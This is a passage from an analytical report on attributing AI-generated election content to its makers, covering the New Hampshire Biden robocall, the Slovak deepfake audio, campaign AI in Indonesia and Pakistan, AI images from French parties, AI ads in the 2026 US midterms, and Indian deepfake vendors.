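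Kramer never answered the suit. A magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire concluded in her *Report and Recommendation* (2025) that he was liable on all four counts, under the Voting Rights Act, the federal robocall law and two state election laws. She set damages for each of the three voters at $500 under the robocall law and $2,000 under the state laws, then tripled the sum to $7,500 because he had acted knowingly. All three had realised that the caller was not Biden, and all had voted. She also recommended a nationwide injunction barring Kramer from, among other things, making election robocalls with faked recordings of people who have not consented. Steven McAuliffe approved the recommendation in his *Order* (2025) on 20 November 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December that Kramer had refused to pay either the $22,500 or the FCC's fine,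 calling the suit a publicity stunt and pointing to his acquittal.

The civil court could reach a different result from the jury because it applied different laws and a lower standard of proof. Its judgment adds little to the attribution, though, because Kramer did not appear and the court treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations as conceded without testing the evidence. He did not contest the FCC's fine either, but the FCC cited the emails, the payments and his own interview, so its order is the better source on who did what.

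### Campaign, vendor or individual

Kramer had also been working for Dean Phillips, a congressman who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination. Phillips had hired him to secure a place on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania. Kramer said that the Phillips campaign "had no idea" about the calls and that he had made them on his own behalf. The law firm Perkins Coie also describes Phillips as a client who did not know of the scheme.

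This part of the story rests mainly on Kramer's word, and he had professional reasons to protect a client. The $150 came through his father, who routinely handled app payments to Kramer's canvassers, so the payment does not show whose money it was. On the other hand, investigators had Kramer's emails and texts, and the FCC identified no instruction or payment from the campaign in its order.

Kramer's stated motive is also open to doubt. He said he wanted to force regulators to act on AI, and he compared himself to a security tester who slips through an airport checkpoint to expose its flaws. He told investigators that he had picked Sullivan partly for her media contacts, which fits with wanting the hoax to make news. But the "shhhhhhh" text and his silence until the magician had spoken don't fit that motive well.

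On the present evidence, Kramer counts as an individual. He is a vendor by trade, but nobody has shown that a client ordered this call. He commissioned it, and the magician was both vendor and maker. If evidence emerged that the Phillips campaign had paid for or ordered the call, the campaign would be the commissioner and Kramer a go-between. Filing the call under "candidates and parties" because of Kramer's Phillips contract would classify him by other work he had done.

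The case also tests whether asking who stood to gain can identify a maker. On the morning after the calls, that reasoning could have led someone to suspect Phillips, the Republicans or a hostile foreign state. Suspecting Phillips would have come closest, since it would have led to his contractor, but on what is now known, Phillips would still have been the wrong party to accuse.

### The Slovak recording

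The Slovak clip runs for two minutes and 13 seconds and shows two still photographs over a poor-quality soundtrack. They are of Monika Tódová, an investigative reporter at the newspaper Denník N, and Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal, pro-Western party Progressive Slovakia. His party was competing for first place with the Smer party of Robert Fico, who opposed arming Ukraine. Voices resembling theirs discuss buying votes in Roma settlements and a hidden payment to Tódová. Tódová and Šimečka both denied that the conversation took place. Robert Barca, a fact-checker at the news agency AFP, pointed to unnatural intonation at specific moments in the recording.

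Smer won the election with almost 23% of the vote, against just under 18% for Progressive Slovakia. The result made the clip famous as the deepfake that swung an election. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, call that reading reductive because it leaves out low trust in institutions, long-standing sympathy for Russia and polls that probably understated Fico's support. Whether the clip changed votes is a separate question from who made it.

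Most of the known chronology comes from two reconstructions. The International Press Institute (IPI), a press-freedom organisation, published one with the German newspaper taz. Kőváry Sólymos (2023) wrote the other, *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, for the Investigative Centre of Ján Kuciak, a Slovak journalism group. The times below are in Bratislava time and follow the IPI version, with one correction explained underneath.

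| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 28 September 2023, 10:04 | Someone creates the video file, according to metadata that Telegram preserved |
| 10:43 | The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reports a statement by Sergei Naryshkin, head of Russia's foreign intelligence service |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, posts the clip on his Telegram channel, forwarded from an account called "Gabika Ha" |
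| 15:05 | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on Facebook |
| 15:58 | Denník N calls it a hoax |
| 16:41 | Slovak police warn of manipulated videos and recordings |
| 21:51 | AFP publishes its analysis |
| Friday 29 September, evening | The Russian state channel Rossiya 1 broadcasts an interview with Harabin |
| Saturday 30 September | Slovaks vote |

The sources disagree about the timing and content of the Russian statement. IPI times the RIA Novosti report at 10:43 in one place and 9:43 in another, and gives the Moscow time as 11:43. Moscow was one hour ahead of Bratislava that September, so 10:43 is the correct Bratislava time. Kőváry Sólymos gives 11:43 "local time", which is probably the Moscow figure. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) says the statement came two hours after Harabin's post and that Naryshkin referred to the recording. RIA's time contradicts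 the first claim, and the other two accounts quote from the statement without mentioning any reference to the recording. RIA therefore published its report after someone had created the file but before Harabin posted it. Naryshkin's service issued the statement before RIA reported it, but nobody has established how long before, so either the statement or the file could have come first.

Harabin had forwarded the clip from "Gabika Ha", which Kőváry Sólymos found was a hidden private account. The interior ministry's Centre for Combating Hybrid Threats, which dealt with disinformation, also identified it as the first account to post the clip on Telegram. Harabin had forwarded posts from it 27 times before, beginning in July 2021. One batch of those posts included photographs of him meeting supporters at a town festival earlier that September, which suggests that the account holder had spent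 the day with him. The account's name resembles that of his wife, Gabriela Harabinová, but nobody has confirmed who owned it. When Kőváry Sólymos called him, Harabin said he did not remember sharing the clip, and he hung up when she asked about the account. In March 2024 his spokesman told taz that sharing it had been a "private decision".

Even if the account's owner were confirmed, that person might not be the maker, since the clip may have circulated in closed groups before it reached the account. The metadata does not help much either, because it dates the video file, and the maker could have generated the voices long before adding the photographs.

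Marček's Facebook posts gave the clip its largest audience, with about 50,000 views, compared with about 13,000 for Harabin's Telegram post. Barca put the total on Facebook above 100,000. When asked where he got the clip, Marček said he received about 300 messages and emails and posted the ones he liked.

The evidence is therefore much stronger for some roles than for others. Harabin's and Marček's own posts prove that Harabin's channel was the first known public publisher and that Marček was the main amplifier. A person close to Harabin probably ran the account that supplied the clip, but this is an inference. It is not known who made the clip or whether anyone commissioned it.

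### Three inquiries and no author

Tódová filed a criminal complaint, and the case has since gone back and forth between police and prosecutors. *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia*, by Slovak fact-checkers for the Central European Digital Media Observatory (CEDMO), gives the fullest account. It reports that the police first decided the recording was not persuasive enough to justify a criminal investigation. IPI reports a refusal by the prosecutor's office in January 2024, so police and prosecutors may have agreed at that stage.

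A prosecutor then ordered an investigation. Women Press Freedom welcomed the decision in *Deepfake Audio Clip Aims to Manipulate Voters and Discredit Journalist Monika Tódová* (2023), a page it updated in March 2024. This time the police questioned Marček, who said he did not know what a deepfake was, and the administrator of a Facebook group, who insisted that the election had been rigged. They did not question Harabin or ask computer experts to examine the metadata. In October 2024 they halted the inquiry because they could not find the perpetrator.

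Tódová objected again, and the prosecutor reopened the case with instructions to focus on finding the author. No result of this third inquiry appears to be public. The two earlier inquiries are weak evidence that the maker can't be traced, because the police had not spoken to the person who first published the clip.

### The argument that Russia made it

Daniel Milo, who headed the hybrid threats centre at the time, worked on the hypothesis that Russia was behind the clip, though this was not an official attribution. "If I were a Russian operative, that's how I would have done it," he told Ondřej Kundra of the Czech weekly Respekt, whose article The Dial published in translation. But he told Denník N that his centre could not prove a connection between the clip and Naryshkin's statement, which it resembled.

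The argument that Russia made the clip, or had someone make it, begins with motive. Russia wanted Progressive Slovakia to lose. On the morning the clip appeared, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of using bribery and intimidation to secure that party's victory, and the story in the clip was similar. A pro-Kremlin politician was the first to publish it, and the next evening Russian state television showed him saying that the election might be rigged.

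The motive is well supported, because Naryshkin's service called Progressive Slovakia an American proxy. But Slovak parties also wanted Progressive Slovakia to lose, and some groups were already using cloned voices. The AI Incident Database's *Deepfake Recordings Allegedly Influence Slovakian Election* collects examples from the same month. Kulturblog, an outlet with financial and staff ties to the far-right Republika party, released a fake endorsement by President Zuzana Čaputová of a Republika candidate. Republika published two videos with cloned voices of Čaputová and Šimečka, and Meta left them up because they carried a disclaimer. On 26 September, a fake clip of Šimečka promising to raise beer prices spread. The database lists the maker of the fraud recording as unknown.

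The clip and the Russian statement on the election could have come out so close together without any coordination. Slovak law forbids campaigning in the last 48 hours before a vote, and the clip appeared just after that period began, when the media and the parties could say little in reply. Anyone planning a smear, in Moscow or Bratislava, had the same reason to choose that Thursday, and the silence period would also have suited a Russian statement.

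Slovak politicians had been talking about a rigged election for months before either of the matching stories appeared. CEDMO traces the theme to the spring of 2023, and Smer and Republika both used it in their campaigns. In surveys, slightly more than half of Slovaks feared manipulation. The stories also differ in their details. Naryshkin accused the American government, while the voices in the clip talk about paying Roma voters and a Slovak journalist. A forger who wanted to harm Šimečka could have taken the idea from the domestic campaign.

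The television interview is the closest link between the clip's first publisher and the Russian state, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody has established when Rossiya 1 recorded the interview. In the transcript IPI published, Harabin alleges that the statistics office had a contract with a firm that worked with the CIA. The firm, ESET, had already rejected that accusation when Moscow made it in 2018. Neither Harabin nor the presenters mention the clip. Russian television had an obvious reason to interview a former minister who backed the invasion of Ukraine, whether or not he had shared the clip the day before.

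The argument that Russia made the clip therefore needs another premise, which its supporters seldom state, that this combination of events would have been much less likely if a Slovak had made the clip on his own initiative. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on that premise. Suppose a reader starts out thinking a Russian and a Slovak maker equally likely. The harm to Progressive Slovakia and the release during the silence period fit both, so they barely change the odds. Suppose also that distribution by pro-Kremlin politicians is 1.2 times as likely if Russia made the clip, and a Russian statement that morning twice as likely. Multiplying the two gives odds of 2.4 to 1, or about 70%, for Russia. If the reader instead starts out thinking a Slovak maker three times as likely, because Slovak groups had been cloning politicians' voices that month, the same evidence puts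 the probability for Russia at about 44%.

Sharing a recording is even weaker evidence of having made it. Harabin and Marček might have shared the clip because they believed it, because it was useful or because someone had asked them to. De Nadal and Jančárik warn that politicians can pass off a deepfake as genuine while claiming to believe it, which outsiders could not distinguish from sincere belief. In New Hampshire, where investigators could read the emails, the firm that sent out the recording had not made it.

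None of this rules out Russian involvement. An intelligence service hiding its part would use a local go-between and a hidden account, which would leave this sort of gap in the evidence. The clip's poor quality is also weak evidence against Russian involvement, since a state agency can do careless work. But IPI goes too far when it concludes that the events clearly show how Russia conducts its information war against the West. Its chronology shows that Russian officials and pro-Kremlin Slovaks were spreading similar claims in the same two days, but it contains no evidence of who produced the recording.

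Several pieces of evidence could still show which of the two explanations is right. Telegram may hold the phone number behind "Gabika Ha". Harabin could say who sent him the clip, or his phone might show it. The date of the Rossiya 1 interview would show whether the channel was in contact with him before he posted. If the maker used a commercial voice service that kept its records, the company may be able to match the recording to an account.

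## Content made by candidates and parties

Parties usually publish their own AI content under their own names, so this class of AI political content has the firmest attributions. By contrast, nobody has claimed the Slovak recording. The class includes anything that a candidate, a party or its staff made or openly authorised. Authorising can mean ordering a picture from an artist, saying publicly that a video is the party's, or publishing an item on an official account as the party's own message.

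Reposting others' content does not count, so this class excludes the AI images of Taylor Swift's fans that Donald Trump reposted. The definition depends on who is responsible for the content, not on who used the AI tool. Indian parties, for instance, often hired firms to make their content. In *AI-pocalypse Now?*, an analysis for the Munich Security Conference, Carr and Köhler (2024) list the elections in India, Indonesia and Pakistan as those with more prolific use of AI.

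### A cartoon general in Indonesia

Prabowo Subianto, the 72-year-old defence minister, won Indonesia's presidential election of 14 February 2024. The army had dismissed him in the late 1990s amid allegations of rights abuses, which he has always denied, and he had lost two earlier presidential races as a fiery nationalist. In the 2024 campaign, billboards, stickers and sweatshirts showed him as a chubby-cheeked cartoon who made finger hearts and cuddled his cat. His new catchphrase was "gemoy", slang for cute and cuddly. A 19-year-old first-time voter quoted in Reuters' *How Generative AI is transforming Indonesia's election* (2024) said gemoy was the main reason she would vote for him.

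Reuters traced the cartoon to Midjourney, an American image generator. It also interviewed two artists, Adriansyah and his wife Lusi Yulistia, who had a commission to make Midjourney pictures of Prabowo and his running mate, the president's son. Lusi said she started from a real photograph and had the software restyle the person in it to suit a theme. Reuters did not identify who had commissioned the couple or establish whether they made the figure on the billboards, and the campaign did not answer its questions.

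The Jakarta Post (2023) reported in November 2023 that Prabowo's team had said its campaign advertisement used AI characters. So the campaign admitted authorising AI imagery, but the designer of the famous cartoon figure is still unnamed. It is also unclear how many people saw the cartoon. TikTok posts tagged #Prabowo had about 19 billion views, but that total covers all posts with the tag, not only those showing the cartoon.

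### Campaign software and volunteer accounts

Indonesian campaigns also used software built on commercial language models. Yose Rizal, a political consultant, told Reuters that his app, Pemilu.AI, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The app combined demographic data about a constituency with material from social media and news sites. Candidates entered their priorities and chose an image to project ("humble" and "religious" were the favourites), and the app drafted speeches, slogans and posts. Rizal said he had sold the service to 700 legislative candidates, which Reuters could not confirm. A speech drafted this way is the candidate's content once the candidate delivers it, even though Rizal's company supplied the tool.

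All three presidential campaigns in Indonesia used their own AI tools. Anies Baswedan's campaign launched a WhatsApp chatbot, built on OpenAI technology, that answered questions about his policies. Prabowo's side had released a similar chatbot in December but soon withdrew it because it answered that the state ideology has seven pillars, when it has five. That answer counts as campaign content even though no staff member wrote it, because the campaign had offered the chatbot to voters as its own. A mistake by a general chatbot that nobody was using to win votes would not count. Ganjar Pranowo's campaign used OpenAI technology for a dashboard that tracked online discussion and predicted talking points. Its output went to staff, so it was not AI political content.

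How much of this ran on OpenAI's models is in dispute. Nine senior campaign staffers told Reuters that many of the tools used them. OpenAI, whose rules barred campaign use, said its first review had found "no evidence" of its tools being used in the election. The staffers' account is more believable because they were describing systems they worked with, and it matches what Rizal and Prabowo's digital coordinator said on the record. Part of the conflict may come from Microsoft hosting Pemilu.AI on its cloud service, where OpenAI may not have seen the traffic.

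The volunteer arm of Prabowo's campaign also built a platform, PrabowoGibran.ai, for what it called its 15,000 "cyber troop" volunteers, who used it to follow public sentiment and share AI-generated art. A separate campaign app let supporters put themselves into AI-generated scenes with the candidate, such as a jungle trek. Supporters made these pictures, but the campaign authorised them by designing the scenes for that purpose. Voters scrolling past would have seen only private accounts praising Prabowo. The platform's art counts as the campaign's because its coordinator, Anthony Leong, told Reuters what the platform was and who it was for.

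Without an admission like Leong's, the same pattern of posts is much harder to classify. Suppose two hundred accounts praise the mayor in AI-worded posts and nobody declares a sponsor. Her campaign may run them, but so may a contractor who wants to keep the city's business, a few devoted admirers, or a rival who hopes reporters will expose the network and blame her. City employees might even run the accounts from their desks, which would make the maker a public body and not a party. The posts would favour the incumbent in every case, so their slant doesn't show who made them. The maker should be recorded as unknown, or at most as inferred, until a payment, a shared login or an insider connects the network to the campaign.

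### A dead president on a party official's account

Suharto, the army general who ruled Indonesia for 32 years, died in 2008. In January 2024, an AI-generated video showed him asking Indonesians to elect the candidates of Golkar, the party he had founded. Erwin Aksa, Golkar's deputy chairman, posted it on Instagram and X. BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* reported at least 4.5 million views in January, and CNN's *AI ‘resurrects’ long dead dictator in murky new era of deepfake electioneering* reported 4.7 million on X by 12 February, so most of these views came soon after the video was released.

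Aksa's post proves that Aksa published the video, but not who made it. BenarNews relied on an Indonesian news report for the claim that the party had made it. Better evidence came from Dara Nasution, a senior digital official at Golkar, who in effect admitted the party's role when she defended the videos to Reuters as "positive messages" and listed the tools used. She said Midjourney and an app called Leonardo AI had produced the image, and software from Eleven Labs, combined with the party's own technology, had produced the voice.

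The clip would have been harder to attribute if Golkar had not commented. Party officials sometimes post on their own behalf, and a deputy chairman could share a clip made by a relative. A party that disowns an official's post may be telling the truth or trying to avoid a backlash. Until someone speaks for the party, an official's personal post is best treated as evidence of the party's involvement, strong if the official handles campaign communications and weak otherwise.

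Golkar's consent makes the video party content, but the party could not consent on Suharto's behalf. On X, critics told Aksa that he had crossed a line by reviving a dead man to endorse a party. Their objection concerns the person portrayed, so it does not affect the classification by maker. The video does not fit Daepp and colleagues' "auth fake" category, since nobody can authorise words on behalf of a man who died sixteen years earlier. BenarNews, CNN and Reuters all call it a deepfake, but it is not one in the narrow sense, since, according to Reuters, Golkar marked the clips as AI-generated and many Indonesians knew that Suharto was dead.

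Three election watchers told Reuters they had not seen AI used to spread false information at scale during Indonesia's election. Aribowo Sasmito, co-founder of the fact-checking organisation Mafindo, thought disinformation was more limited than in 2019. The AI content that Indonesians noticed was mostly promotional material from the campaigns and parties.

### Imran Khan's authorised voice and a forged one

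In Pakistan, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI) used AI because its leader, former prime minister Imran Khan, was in prison. He had been in jail since August 2023, and a conviction kept him out of the election of 8 February 2024. PTI said the authorities did not allow it to hold rallies, so in December 2023 it held one online, which ended with a speech in an AI-generated version of Khan's voice.

Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023) gives the party's account of how it made the speech. Khan sent a shorthand script through his lawyers. Party staff expanded it into a speech in his style, then used an Eleven Labs tool, which can imitate a voice from existing recordings, to turn the text into audio. They laid the four-minute result over old footage and photographs and put genuine clips of Khan at the beginning and end. A caption appeared at intervals with the words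 "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes". More than 4.5 million people watched the five-hour event on Facebook, X and YouTube, although the monitoring group NetBlocks recorded seven hours of restrictions on social media.

Some listeners believed Khan had really given the speech, despite the party's caption. Azhar Mashwani, who handled Khan's social media, told Dawn that they believed this because the voice was a "60 to 65 per cent match". Mixing real clips with the cloned voice probably added to the confusion.

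The evidence that Khan approved the words comes from his party and lawyers. Logically Facts' *Imran Khan's PTI to boycott polls?* (2024) reports the party's statement that it generated the December audio after his lawyers had approved it. Two days after the vote, PTI released a video of about a minute in which the cloned voice claimed victory and rejected Nawaz Sharif's rival claim. The New York Times' *Imran Khan’s ‘Victory Speech’ From Jail Shows A.I.’s Peril and Promise* (2024) reports that the video carried a disclaimer about its AI origins. The speech praised the turnout, so someone probably wrote part of it after the polls closed, when there was little time to get notes out of a prison. Staff may therefore have supplied more of the wording than in December. Either way, the party published the speech as its own, which is enough for the classification.

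The day before the election, another recording in Khan's voice appeared. The voice listed the party's real grievances, including the arrests of its workers and the loss of its ballot symbol, and ended by saying that PTI had decided to boycott the vote. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani outlet, found the recording on the X account of a user called Javed Iqbal, whose post reached 172,200 views. PTI denied any boycott the same day.

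There is good evidence that AI produced this clip. Tanmay Srivastava, a specialist in audio forensics, told Logically Facts that the pitch was flat, that the "s" and "t" sounds were mechanical, and that someone had apparently added background noise afterwards. A team at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur ran four detection models and concluded with high confidence that the clip was AI-generated. Soch Fact Check called it only "likely" AI-generated.

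There is no comparable evidence about who made the audio. The AI Incident Database's *Alleged Deepfake Audio of Imran Khan Calls for Election Boycott* lists the developer as unknown and names only "social media accounts" as spreading it. PTI blamed "the controlled media". The party's opponents stood to gain if its voters stayed at home, but AFP's *Fractious poll fertile ground for disinformation* (2024) reported that false boycott claims also targeted Sharif's party.

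Pakistani voters could check PTI's own channels to see whether the party had authorised a recording. Detection software could not have separated Khan's victory speech from the boycott call, because both were AI-made, and a forger could have copied the caption too.

### How much party content was beneficial

Khan's speeches are probably among the beneficial uses in the IPIE's database. According to CIVICUS, the IPIE judged 38% of the incidents involving parties and candidates beneficial, or about 21 of 54. Sebastian Valenzuela, the panel's chief science officer, said in the IPIE's press release that party use was "sometimes aimed to inform and engage".

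The 38% figure depends heavily on who is judging. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told The New York Times that Khan's case served a good end by letting a jailed man speak to his supporters, but also undermined people's belief in what they see and hear. The Prabowo cartoon is just as hard to judge, because it drew young people into the election but replaced the record of a general accused of abuses with a cuddly mascot. The IPIE's press release describes the harmful incidents as those "portrayed as" harmful, so the ratings may partly reflect the tone of the press coverage. The 38% is reasonable evidence that a substantial minority of reported party uses were benign, but poor evidence about the ordinary drafting and translation that never made the news, where the benign share is probably higher.

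### Unlabelled party images in Europe

European parties mostly used AI for illustrations. In *Artificial Elections*, a report by the non-profit AI Forensics, Romano, Schueler and colleagues (2024) studied the French campaigns for the European Parliament and the national legislature. They reviewed the accounts of 31 French parties from 1 May to 28 June 2024, according to Euronews' *Far-right, including France's National Rally, use AI to support political messaging* (2024). They found 51 AI-generated images on Facebook, Instagram and X, none of them labelled. Three right-wing parties, the Rassemblement National, Reconquête and Les Patriotes, made such images an integral part of their campaigns, often to support messages against immigration or the European Union.

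Fifty-one images is a small number, less than one a day from all 31 parties combined. Salvatore Romano told Euronews that it was "just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, because researchers can identify only images that look AI-made or that a detection tool recognises, but any estimate of the total is a guess.

The French parties published these images on their official accounts, so there is no doubt who is responsible for them, but researchers had to infer that AI was used. A label would have settled the question, and only the parties and the platforms could have added one. More often, the maker is unknown. Experts were confident that the boycott audio was made with AI, for example, but knew nothing about who made it.

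Other work on the 2024 European campaign also points to the far right. DFRLab's *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024) found AI imagery in the campaign of Identity and Democracy, a Europe-wide coalition that had signed a code of conduct on AI in the election. Two member parties, the Rassemblement National and Italy's Lega, also used AI imagery. Democracy Reporting International, which reviewed the campaign for the Kofi Annan Foundation's *The Generative AI Factor at the Ballot Box* (2024), counted far-right parties in France, Germany and Italy among the most prolific users. DFRLab's investigation started with far-right parties, so it cannot show that others abstained. The AI Forensics search is better evidence of the balance because it covered parties of every leaning.

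One typical video, by Reconquête leader Éric Zemmour, consisted of AI images of what he presented as the results of Emmanuel Macron's presidency, including mass immigration and unsafe streets. Claes de Vreese, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, told the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) that AI quickly produces striking images that suit far-right messages.

AI Forensics repeated the exercise for the French municipal elections of 2026 in *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026), published four months before the EU's disclosure duty took effect. It found that most of the AI content that parties uploaded still had no label, even when the files contained a watermark such as SynthID, an invisible signal that Google's tools embed in what they generate. It also found that AI-made material was increasingly replacing handmade campaign material.

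### Paid AI advertising in the 2026 American midterms

In the United States, AI played a marginal role in paid campaigning in 2024 but was central to several races by 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. Its running totals for the 2026 midterms are below. The October figures come from *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), and the final figures come from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

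| Count | Ads | Spending | Ads from the Republican side | Ads with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 52% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| To 11 October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | over 70% |
| After the election | not given | $187 million | 90% | not given |

The money paid for airtime and online promotion, and AI may have contributed only a few seconds of a given ad. Rogelberg notes that uses of AI can range from replacing stock footage of a handshake to recreating a candidate's likeness. Based on Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), AI ads accounted for roughly 1% of May spending on races for Congress and governor.

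The project found ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and its own coders, and Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) calls the totals an undercount because many uses of AI leave no visible trace. Closer searching may account for some of the more than three-thousandfold rise since 2024, because the coders only began flagging AI in May 2026, but it can't account for all of it. The tiny 2024 figure also leaves out AI use outside advertising, which Gueorguieva and colleagues detected in campaign websites, emails and X posts from that year.

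The partisan gap also looks wider in paid ads than in websites, emails and posts. In the websites, emails and posts of 2023 to 2025, Republicans' average score for AI content was only about 5% higher than Democrats'. Incumbency mattered more, with incumbents scoring about 20% lower than challengers. The Republican side was responsible for at least four in five paid AI ads from September onwards. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters were more receptive because their leaders promoted AI. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republicans said such ads were cheaper and easier to make. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery had made it seem normal. As recently as November 2025, a study had found campaigns wary of a bad reaction from the press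 and public.

Some of these ads, sponsored by named candidates, did what people had feared in 2024. Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, released a deepfake of his Democratic opponent, Senator Jon Ossoff. In Texas, an ad for the Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton showed an AI-made version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico answered that Paxton's side was "lying about a candidate". The crayon suggests that the ad was meant more to mock Talarico than to pass as real, and many viewers would have recognised the AI. Ridout doubts that recognising it is enough, because a false claim may stay with voters who know that the picture is fake.

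The project's categories combine candidates with outside groups that support them, so the 90% in the final count cannot be treated as the share made by Republican candidates and their party. Many of these groups are legally barred from coordinating their advertising with the candidate. An ad by an independent group that the candidate neither ordered nor approved falls outside the definition used here, even if it helps the candidate. American political ads must state who paid for them, but not which consultancy or editor ran the AI tool.

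## Content made by hired vendors and consultants

In India, which held a general election between 19 April and 1 June 2024, many of the people who ran AI tools for campaigns spoke to reporters under their own names about their clients and prices. Their accounts are the main evidence about the firms that campaigns hire, but they need checking because the same people were looking for customers.

Vendors make AI content for paying clients, usually a party, a candidate or a public relations agency working for one. News-based databases mostly record the client, which is one reason the IPIE found commercial actors in only 6% of incidents.

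### What Indian campaigns ordered

India had nearly a billion eligible voters in 2024, with 22 official languages and thousands of dialects. Candidates could meet only a small fraction of these voters, and vendors offered AI-generated content as a substitute.

The best-known vendor is Divyendra Singh Jadoun, a former student politician from Rajasthan who taught himself face-swapping during the Covid lockdowns and calls himself "The Indian Deepfaker". By the spring of 2024 his firm, Polymath Synthetic Media Solutions, had nine people and had completed five AI campaigns for a total of $55,000, according to WIRED's *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes. Political Candidates Approve* (2024).

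Dubbed speeches were the oldest product. In 2020 Sagar Vishnoi, a consultant who later partnered with Jadoun, produced a video in which Manoj Tiwari, a Delhi politician from the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), appeared to speak English and Haryanvi, neither of which he speaks. The video went to 5,800 WhatsApp groups with no mention of AI. By 2024 vendors were also selling campaign songs and phone calls that greeted each voter by name. Some calls asked for a vote, and others only wished the voter a happy birthday or religious holiday.

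Campaigns also hired firms to recreate dead politicians as endorsers. Polymath recreated Y. S. Rajasekhara Reddy, who died in a helicopter crash in 2009, to support his son, then chief minister of Andhra Pradesh. In the southern state of Tamil Nadu, the firm Muonium AI made a video of M. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister who died in 2018. Dawn's *Ghost in the machine* describes him praising his son M. K. Stalin, who held the office in 2024. Muonium's founder, Senthil Nayagam, came to this work through the film industry. He told Shukla (2024), in *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India*, that mourning families asked him to recreate their relatives after he put a dead singer's voice on a film star's song.

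### How a clone reached a voter's phone

Parties often ordered content through intermediaries. Jadoun said that parties do not approach his firm directly, according to Index on Censorship's *How artificial intelligence is influencing elections in India* (2024), and Open Magazine's *Living Dangerously with Deepfakes* reported that he worked for the parties' public relations agencies. A studio might therefore know which agency paid it but not who in the party had asked for the work.

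In April 2024 WIRED watched Jadoun film Shakti Singh Rathore, a BJP politician in Ajmer who was campaigning for the party but not standing himself. Rathore had about 15 minutes to talk about election issues in front of a green screen. Jadoun told him to look at the camera and move only his lips, because other movement would spoil the result. What Rathore said hardly mattered, since Jadoun mainly needed samples of his voice.

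Software then generated new sentences in that voice, with a different name in each copy. In the video greetings that Jadoun described to Open Magazine, the leader appeared to say the recipient's name in a fabricated opening, and a genuine recording followed. Personalising calls also requires a list of people to call. The BJP's app for party workers, SARAL, showed Rathore thousands of local residents who had received government benefits. He told WIRED that the data came "from the party". The law is unclear on whether parties should have such data.

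Finally, the campaign or its vendor sent out the result by bulk phone call or WhatsApp. Rathore's clone was meant to reach 300,000 potential voters around Ajmer.

Most calls were one-way recordings, but Jadoun was also developing calls that could hold a conversation. Software turned the voter's words into text, a language model from the French company Mistral drafted a reply, and the cloned voice spoke it. He told Shukla that such agents were "a hundred times more dangerous than deepfakes", a claim that also advertised them. The version that WIRED saw was slow to answer and once got stuck repeating a phrase. In a trial with real voters, one call was so loud that it sounded like screaming. Diggaj Mogra, whose firm oversees the BJP's network of 20,000 call-centre operators, said the AI call systems on offer fell short of what vendors promised.

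### Prices and volumes

The table gives the main figures that reporters collected on four firms.

| Firm | Work for the 2024 general election | Volume or price |
|---|---|---|
| Polymath | Avatars, voice clones, songs, a dead politician's endorsement | About $1,500 for an avatar and $720 for a voice clone |
| iToConnect | Calls in Telangana and Andhra Pradesh | 25 million calls in two weeks, at about half a rupee each |
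| IndiaSpeaks Research Lab | Calls in Tamil Nadu, some in the voice of the late J. Jayalalithaa, a former chief minister | 250,000 personalised calls in a former chief minister's voice |
| Muonium AI | Video of M. Karunanidhi | Not given |

The low price of AI calls explains much of the demand for them. Abhishek Pasupulety of iToConnect told WIRED that a call from a human call centre cost about four rupees, eight times as much as an AI call. At those rates, 25 million AI calls cost about $150,000, while the same number of human calls would have cost $1.2 million.

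The national totals are less reliable. A large business-messaging operator told WIRED that Indians had received more than 50 million calls with AI voice clones in the two months before voting began. WIRED put the market for authorised deepfakes at $60 million, while Shukla and New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections* (2024) put the parties' spending at about $50 million. None of them explains how the estimate was made. At half a rupee each, 50 million calls would cost $300,000, or $3 million at ten times that rate. Polymath's $55,000 is about 0.1% of $50 million. Big consultancies charged far more than Jadoun did, so the estimate could still be right, but the reported sales fall far short of it.

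The call totals are also hard to reconcile. If the periods they cover overlap, one firm working in two states placed about half of all the AI calls in the country. That is possible, since iToConnect had made 20 million such calls for 15 politicians before the 2023 state elections, but everyone who gave a figure had a reason to exaggerate the size of the business.

Chauchard and Garimella (2026), in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, studied WhatsApp messages donated by users in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, and estimated that at least 1.1% of the images were AI-made. Most of the AI images were harmless greetings, religious pictures and patriotic art. The study counted images, so it does not contradict the vendors' figures on calls, but it suggests that ordinary voters in the state saw little of the vendors' visual work.

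### What creators told Daepp and colleagues

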